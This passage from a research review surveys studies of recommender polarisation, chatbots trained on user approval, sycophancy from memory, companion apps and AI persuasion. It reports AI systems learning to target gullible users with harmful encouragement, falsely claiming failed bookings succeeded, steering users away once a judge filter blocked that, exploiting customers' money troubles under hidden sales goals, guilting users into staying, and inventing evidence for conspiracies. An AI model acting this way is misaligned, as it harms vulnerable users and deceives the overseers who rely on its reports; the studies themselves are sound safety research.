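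*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found less influence from video recommendations. It reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site that imitated YouTube. The experiments altered the recommendations to create "filter bubbles", in which people see mostly one political side, and "rabbit holes", which lead to more extreme content. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on people's attitudes in the short term. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to a summary from the University of Pennsylvania.

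This result is compatible with the one from X, because a single session is much shorter than a week of daily use, and a video can favour one side without expressing contempt for the other. The YouTube experiments are evidence against the popular idea that a few extreme recommendations can quickly transform an ordinary viewer's politics.

### What engagement ranking selects

If hostile posts make people colder towards their opponents, it matters whether ordinary ranking promotes those posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing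 which list each came from.

The algorithm's tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. After reading them, people said they felt worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. People were rating their reactions to single tweets, so these results do not show a lasting change in attitudes.

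The researchers also asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological list (by 0.18). Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. The algorithm's predictions of engagement were therefore useful to the company, but for political content they were a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

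Ranking by what people say they want also has a drawback, because it might expose them to fewer opposing views. Milli and colleagues built a third list from the ten tweets that each person rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The evidence is limited, however, because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

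### When viewing changes but tastes do not

Many claims that recommenders change people rest on viewing histories. If someone watched cooking videos in January and political rants in June, the recommender may have influenced them, but their viewing could also have changed without any change in their tastes.

One possible cause is selection, a change in who is watching, as when readers with broad tastes left the football-heavy news service. Suppose a video site has 50 casual viewers who always spend 10% of their viewing time on political videos and 50 enthusiasts who always spend 50%. The average is 30%. If 40 casual viewers leave, the average rises to (10 × 10% + 50 × 50%) ÷ 60, or about 43%.

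Following the same people over time prevents this mistake, but researchers can still confuse a change in what people watch with a change in what they want. Suppose Nora watches 60% of the political videos a site shows her and 20% of the music videos. In her first week, the site shows her 50 of each, so she watches 30 political videos and 10 music videos, and politics makes up 75% of her viewing. The site learns from this and later shows her 90 political videos and 10 music videos. She now watches 54 political videos and 2 music videos, so politics makes up 96% of her viewing. The recommender has changed what Nora watches, but she is still as likely as before to watch a video of either type when the site shows her one.

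A better test would be to show Nora 50 videos of each type again. If she again watched 30 and 10, the site would have no evidence that her tastes had changed. If she watched 40 and 5, her tastes would probably have shifted, but an election or new friends might have caused the shift. To attribute it to the recommender, researchers would need to compare people randomly assigned to different recommendations.

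Evidence from YouTube suggests that people's own choices explain much of the extreme viewing there. Milli and colleagues cite studies that found viewers often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of another study, as saying that a person who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do.

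Selection and influence can also affect each other. Milli and colleagues treated the accounts users followed as a baseline for what users had deliberately chosen, but warned that an algorithm shapes this baseline over time, because people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. The later experiment on X found this effect. A study that counts every follow as the user's own choice will therefore underestimate the algorithm's influence.

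### Why slow changes are hard to rule out

The field experiments lasted between a single viewing session and three months, and they are good at detecting large, fast effects. Suppose a feed made people 0.2 degrees colder towards the other party each month, or 0.6 degrees over three months. A study the size of the reranking experiments on X would usually fail to detect this, because their confidence intervals extended about 2 degrees either side of the estimate. At the same rate, the effect would reach 24 degrees after ten years. It might also level off or fade, and a short experiment could not distinguish these possibilities.

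The experiments also measured political attitudes far more than tastes. Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed people's views on current events but not their party loyalty or feelings towards opponents, perhaps because these are among the more stable attitudes that surveys measure. None of the studies tested whether people came to prefer short clips to long films, or outrage to analysis, when offered both. The closest measure was which accounts people chose to follow, which X's algorithm did affect.

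Finally, experiments that change individual users' feeds leave the rest of the platform unchanged. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, people learn to write more of them, and these reach users with chronological feeds too. Both groups in the experiment are then exposed to the additional angry posts, so comparing them doesn't measure this part of the algorithm's influence. Measuring it would require changing the algorithm for whole communities, for long enough that people change what they post.

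## Can a chatbot trained on user feedback learn to single out vulnerable people?

The simulated recommender that learned to polarise its users told them apart by counting their clicks on different articles. A chatbot can get far more information about its users, because people describe their problems to it in detail. Many chatbots also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and developers can use these free ratings for training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when some users approve of replies that harm them. They call these users "gameable", meaning that a system can obtain their approval by harmful means.

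### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it replied to simulated users whose opening messages another language model had written. A language model playing the user then rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make replies like the thumbs-up examples more likely and replies like the thumbs-down examples less likely, then used the updated chatbot in the next round.

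They ran this loop in four settings:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or drink, and likes encouragement | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, ignore the failure or cast doubt on the trip |
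| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, and may rate the chatbot higher after enjoying it | To leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead |
| Political questions | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked for permission to sell medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her to watch the stock so nobody would notice.

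Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Models from Google's Gemma-2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour. Training covered only one or two replies per conversation. Exploratory runs with up to ten replies did not produce significantly more harm, probably because training became unstable. The short optimisation horizon did not prevent this behaviour, because the approval came within the same conversation.

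### Two users in a hundred

Every simulated user in these runs was gameable. That is unrealistic for therapy conversations, since many people who ask for help with drinking would dislike being told to drink. The researchers therefore mixed gameable users with others who rated honest advice highly. The chatbot could read notes on each user, which described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on it and the others as independent.

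With only 2% of users gameable, the chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while advising the rest properly.

An example shows why training produces this split. Suppose gameable users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and honest advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, encouraging everyone gets an average rating of 2.14, and advising everyone honestly gets 7.90. Encouraging only the gameable users and advising the rest honestly gets 8.02, the highest average possible.

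A company tracking the average score would hardly notice a gain of 0.12 points. But training adjusts the chatbot based on individual conversations, and with a gameable user the difference is 6 points. A chatbot that treats everyone alike can't reach the highest score, so training rewards it for using any sign that a user is gameable. A chatbot that has learned to do this has a user model, although nobody designed one.

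The word "gullible" might have made the task too easy, so the researchers tried other cues. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to encourage the users who liked red, and did so faster than with the original notes. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, and the chatbot could tell them apart only by how the conversation developed. After training, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

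But in these versions half the users were gameable, not 2%. With the scores in the example, encouragement raises the chatbot's expected score only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. A slight hint is enough to establish that when half of all users are gameable, but when only 2% are, the hint has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. A favourite colour that perfectly separated the two groups would still work, but vague hints in a conversation might not.

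The colour experiment also shows that a user model can be harmful even if it contains little psychological information. Removing words such as "gullible" or "lonely" from a chatbot's notes would not prevent targeting if the notes still included an innocent detail that correlated with those traits.

Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, which requires only a general model of humans, but not tricks for particular raters. Raters who chat with the model themselves are the exception, because their messages reveal something about them.

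### Remedies that partly failed

The researchers first tried adding standard safety examples to each round of training. Harmful behaviour in therapy talk fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge conversations and remove those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. Users would eventually discover that a booking was false, but they might never realise that the chatbot had steered them away from making one.

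The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In booking help and action advice, the judge missed much of the harmful behaviour. In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge caught most of it, but the chatbot still became harmful after training on borderline replies that the judge had passed.

Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often showed little change after training. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety examples improved the scores of chatbots that were still harmful in therapy conversations. A test that averages over ordinary questions is unlikely to detect behaviour that appears only with a few people.

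The researchers also asked a chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the chatbot almost always presented harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's background, so a reader would rarely have found an admission of bad intent. However, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

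No real person took part in these experiments. Some of the settings were artificial, since the booking tool always failed and harmful actions always turned out well for the user. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that targeting can emerge, not how often it does. Their argument holds even if only a small minority of real users reward harmful replies, provided those users give ratings often and consistently enough for the model to learn the pattern.

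### Training on real users' ratings

Real ratings are much sparser than the simulated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Meta that used the heart reactions users can give to a chatbot's messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

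In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without this reward. It was more positive and bubbly, but scored lower on the models that measured helpfulness and safety. Too much weight on hearts also led to repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often add a heart when they end a chat warmly. These results show that training on real approval can produce approval-seeking behaviour. The overall rate of hearts cannot show whether the chatbot treated a small group of users differently.

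On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, including better use of memory, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

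Before the release, the chatbot did well on most of OpenAI's tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead. As in the simulations, approval pulled the chatbot towards harmful agreement and standard tests missed it. OpenAI described a general change in behaviour, not one aimed at vulnerable users. Because the company had changed several things at once, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

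One explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined this at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three collections of human judgements. They calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in judgements by paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes by users of the website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a dataset from five countries.

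The preference was often strongest where the user was right, so people weren't generally rewarding flattery. But there were exceptions, such as a 23.4-point difference when Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' grading model labelled invalid. Small averages are only partly reassuring, because a chatbot that can detect such cases could learn to flatter people only then.

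### Does memory make a chatbot more agreeable?

OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence that memory did so generally. Later studies tested memory directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages written for synthetic users and measured how often the models accepted a claim that they should have challenged or qualified.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The effect therefore depends on information about the user, not just on extra text. However, the researchers wrote each message to suit its user, so the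 user's own profile may also have made some doubtful claims seem more plausible.

Without a profile, conversations with personal content raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.55 points, even when they came from a different user. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message. A chatbot can also adjust to someone without stored information about them. With no profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that showed a lot.

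Jain and Park (2025) found a similar result with real chat histories in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, which used two weeks of context from 38 people. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, including a 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Context made the models more likely to reflect a user's viewpoint only when they could infer that viewpoint accurately. Some models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations that contained nothing about the user, whereas the Meta researchers found no such effect with their technical conversation.

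*Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats, largely because of the step that extracts memories from those chats. A short note may record a user's opinion but leave out the doubts they expressed about it. *PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of stored information that can encourage sycophancy: strong beliefs, parts of a person's identity and claims to expertise.

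All these studies measured the chatbots' answers, not how the answers affected people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Myra Cheng and others, whose title states that sycophantic AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence".

### Vulnerable people in real conversations

The largest study of real use comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The models looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

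Severe cases were rare. The most common type, in which Claude might, for example, confirm a delusion about a government plot, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). In roughly 1 in 300 conversations, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. False beliefs usually arose because Claude validated what users already suspected, rather than because it invented something.

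In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe risk and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. When users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not reflect their values, the share of thumbs-up was well below average, often because they already regretted it. A rating given before the harm becomes apparent can therefore reward the behaviour that caused it.

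Developers do not have to train chatbots directly on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies and used the model to select from up to 32 answers to each. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies, so the model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for them, but it did not reliably filter them out either.

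The risk rose with the user's vulnerability. The chatbot may have been targeting vulnerable people, but people in crisis are also more likely to ask a chatbot to confirm a fear or make a decision for them, which could also explain the increase. To separate these explanations, researchers have to vary only the signs of vulnerability in a conversation.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models acting as company assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended to customers, then added a hidden instruction to get the customer to choose the other one. The customer's message said either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. Other pairs of messages contrasted anxiety with calm, little knowledge with some, and having nobody to talk to with having family and friends.

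In one case, an airline's assistant advised a customer who was short of money to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund, and gave the tight budget as a reason. Across nine open models, the hidden instruction increased the use of a customer's finances as a sales argument by 10.4 percentage points more when money was tight than when it wasn't. For anxiety, the difference was 6.7 points. The models exploited customers' lack of knowledge less than they exploited customers' knowledge, and whether a customer had anybody to talk to made no difference. Twelve of the 15 models exploited distress or money trouble. GPT-6.1-sol barely followed the hidden instruction.

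The basic instruction gave the models a goal but no tactic. They linked money trouble to sales pressure on their own, without the kind of training that Williams and colleagues used. Once a customer had revealed a weakness, the models' general knowledge of people was enough for them to exploit it. This does not show that they would exploit customers if they had no sales goal.

Filters may have trouble catching such replies. Language models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy in recognising exploitative replies, when guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on types of vulnerability missing from their training data.

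### Companion apps that discourage leaving

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most earn more when people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the users. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then said it had to go.

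Five of the apps tried to keep the user from leaving in 37.4% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving early, and others hinted at something interesting still to come or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, never tried to keep the user from leaving.

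The audit doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Designers may have written it into a character, or the underlying model may have learned it from fiction or from users' reactions. Williams and colleagues note that Chai's developer has published work on training chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps. So training for engagement can't by itself explain the differences between them.

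The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations, so the companions had almost no information about the user. Longer relationships give a companion more information to use. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, and most also shared excerpts from their chats. Some said their companions became better at validating them as the chatbots learned about their lives. One companion kept asking its user to prove her love, and another threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up. The study was too small and selective to show how common such behaviour is.

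Some of these behaviours are associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs from people who had experienced delusional spirals with chatbots. It found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. People who were already absorbed may have been more likely to receive such messages. But a developer who rewarded conversation length would reinforce these behaviours whatever the reason for the link.

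De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. After an ordinary farewell from the chatbot, participants stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent another 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Every manipulative farewell kept people longer than the ordinary one. Curiosity and anger helped explain the effect, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative farewell, about three-quarters of participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

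Every participant in a group received the same fixed farewell, so the effect did not depend on a user model. A system that chose the line most likely to work on each person might have a larger effect, but the experiment did not test this. In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to stop using the app. A company that trained its companion chatbot only on what happens just after a goodbye would miss this.

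## How strongly do language models change minds, in experiments and in daily use?

Most studies of flattering or exploitative chatbots record what the chatbot wrote but not whether the user's views changed. Persuasion experiments measure those views directly, and in large ones a single conversation with a chatbot typically shifts opinions by around ten points on a 100-point scale. Researchers disagree about how much of this effect carries over to daily life.

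### The standard experiment

In the usual experiment, participants rate how much they agree with a statement, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations", before and after a chatbot argues for it. A control group either has no conversation or chats with an AI about something neutral. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

If the persuaded group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 49, the effect is 9 percentage points. Everyone may have moved by nine points, or a few people may have moved much further, so this doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides. Someone who goes from 30 to 39 still disagrees with the statement.

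The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, worked with several universities on the largest set of these experiments. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) covers 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges but had seven on average, which took about nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o changed their views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

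### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed to be the same size, differed by 3.50 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

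The researchers also optimised some models for persuasion. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.32 points for open models. It raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations brought no significant gain.

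The models' instructions mattered too. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Two techniques that depend more on understanding the listener did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories.

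Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation, whether true or false. Each additional claim was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions.

Models were often less accurate when they made more claims. A fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate overall, but the share for the newer GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to focus on information. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness also lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for false claims.

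The false claims may have been a by-product of making so many claims overall. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims the model would make in that setup would be inaccurate.

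### AI against expert persuaders

These effects are easier to judge when compared with what a skilled person can achieve in the same time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in four experiments with 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They did not tell the 6,923 people targeted for persuasion whether their partner was a human or an AI.

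Three of the experiments concerned ten British policies. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
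| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

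The fourth experiment measured donations. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

### Volume of information or insight into the listener?

The AI might have won because it understood its listeners better, or because it could write more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore limited some of the AI systems to about 55 words per reply and delayed their replies to match the debaters' pace. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

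The slower AI had the same general model of people. If better insight into people had given it a large advantage, some of that advantage should have remained at human speed. The amount of information changed most, with checkable claims falling from about 37 to 12 per conversation. On a 100-point scale, participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well they felt understood fell by 7.

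Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. In a study of voters by Lin and colleagues, chatbots lost more than half of their persuasive power when they could not use facts and evidence, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. *Just the Facts* (2026) similarly found that removing facts made chatbots worse at arguing people out of conspiracy theories.

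This evidence favours volume over insight as the explanation for persuasion, but it doesn't rule out insight. Short replies contain fewer claims, but they also have less room to address a listener's particular concerns, and choosing relevant facts takes some understanding of people. It is unclear why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, a long list might look like a strong case, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener. In the last case, volume would partly replace a user model, because a persuader could try many arguments without knowing which one would work.

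The donation result is harder to attribute to information. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation achieves, but people also rated it as more empathetic than the canvassers. Earlier work had found information-dense conversations less effective at prompting political action.

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers a different explanation for AI's persuasiveness. In the studies it describes, people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person wrote them. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people regard an AI's position as fixed, so they see little reason to try to change it. This could have contributed to the AI's lead over the debaters, since limiting the AI to human speed also made it seem more human.

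### How long the effect lasts

One month after the 2025 conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the initial effect remained. When Lin's team contacted voters again some weeks later, about a third of the change in their opinions had persisted.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments with debaters and canvassers, whose participants rated the same policies again 5 to 10 months later. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

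Some of the effect remained after months, which suggests that people were not just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. But 1.9 points is small, and these results do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

People normally use a chatbot to get something done, not to debate a policy that a researcher has chosen. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot. A third did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

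Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a normal distribution, the first shift would move someone from the middle to about the 51st percentile, and the second to the 64th. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the two effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. These percentage points measure the share of people choosing an answer, so they are not comparable with points on the agreement scale.

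The open conversation had a large effect, so the participants were probably not just hard to persuade. The stealth chatbot had to hide its purpose and wait for its topic to come up, which presumably kept it from presenting dozens of facts in a row. If chatbots persuade through the volume of information they present, stealth removes much of their advantage.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment covered one economic policy, but a chatbot would have more opportunities to persuade people on subjects they often raise, such as their health or relationships.

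### Do laboratory effects carry into the world?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects measured in experiments do not carry over to daily use, at least in politics. Participants in an experiment have agreed to give a chatbot their attention, while a campaign has to win that attention first. In the 2026 American midterm elections, one campaign found that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot. If each voter who replied moved by ten points, the average change across all the voters targeted would be 0.17 points.

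Tadepalli also mentions that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in those elections. Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending, yet Democrats did about four points better than polls had predicted in key races. This is weaker evidence, because advertisements are not conversations and polls can be wrong for many reasons. The reply rate also needs some care as evidence of persuasion, because CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns using these messages to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

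Simon agrees that winning people's attention is difficult, but thinks changing a view they already hold is even harder. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A campaign would therefore spend about a quarter to a half less, a useful but limited saving.

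However, hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these conversations can shift political views, and that companies could decide which positions their models will argue for. Getting people's attention is a serious problem for a campaign that contacts strangers, but much less of one for a company whose chatbot people already use. The stealth experiment is closer to the company's situation, and its small effect is reassuring. Still, if a shift of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question held across ten million users, 100,000 of them would give a different answer.

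Covert influence may work much better when someone has asked for help with a choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, without telling the participants. They report that persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled the selection of sponsored books.

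*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of harmful advice with 233 participants. Each scenario described a financial or emotional problem with one good option and three harmful ones, such as an overpriced product or blaming oneself for a conflict. Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three assistants. The first was meant to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of established psychological tactics.

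In financial scenarios, people moved towards a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. With the helpful assistant, they did so in 28% of cases according to the paper's main results and 36% according to its abstract. In emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative assistants and 13% with the helpful one. Giving a manipulative assistant the tactics made almost no difference, so a hidden aim and the model's general knowledge were enough to produce the effect. Most participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

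The choices were hypothetical, and people might check advice more carefully if their own money were at stake. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, some of whom could be easier to manipulate. Together with the book experiment, the trial suggests that the weak effect of stealth on political opinions is no reason to assume it would also be weak in shopping assistants or personal advice.

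### Requiring the chatbot to be accurate

If people are persuaded by claims they cannot check, one remedy is to restrict what the chatbot may claim. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked with a model that argued either for or against it. The researchers compared belief before and after the conversation. They left out a control group because earlier studies had found almost no change after unrelated chats.

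The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief in a theory by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against it. OpenAI's safeguards had little effect, since a version with almost all of them removed performed similarly. When the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, arguing for a theory raised belief by just 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0.

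Part of the improvement came from the 15% or so of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory. In these conversations, it often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points. When the model did promote the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. It could still select suggestive facts and leave out the context, which is known as paltering. Like the selective arguments that Breakey analyses, paltering can mislead people without false statements.

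Requiring accuracy made a model less persuasive about conspiracy theories, even though inventing information had not made a model more persuasive in the earlier experiments. The difference in topics probably explains this. Both sides of an ordinary policy debate can draw on plenty of true facts, but 91% of the conspiracy claims were false. An accuracy rule may therefore protect people from false beliefs without doing much to stop one-sided persuasion about taxes or housing.

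The rule also depends on whoever controls the model. Costello and colleagues gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the theories and raised belief in them by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build in some resistance, but three of the four models had too little.

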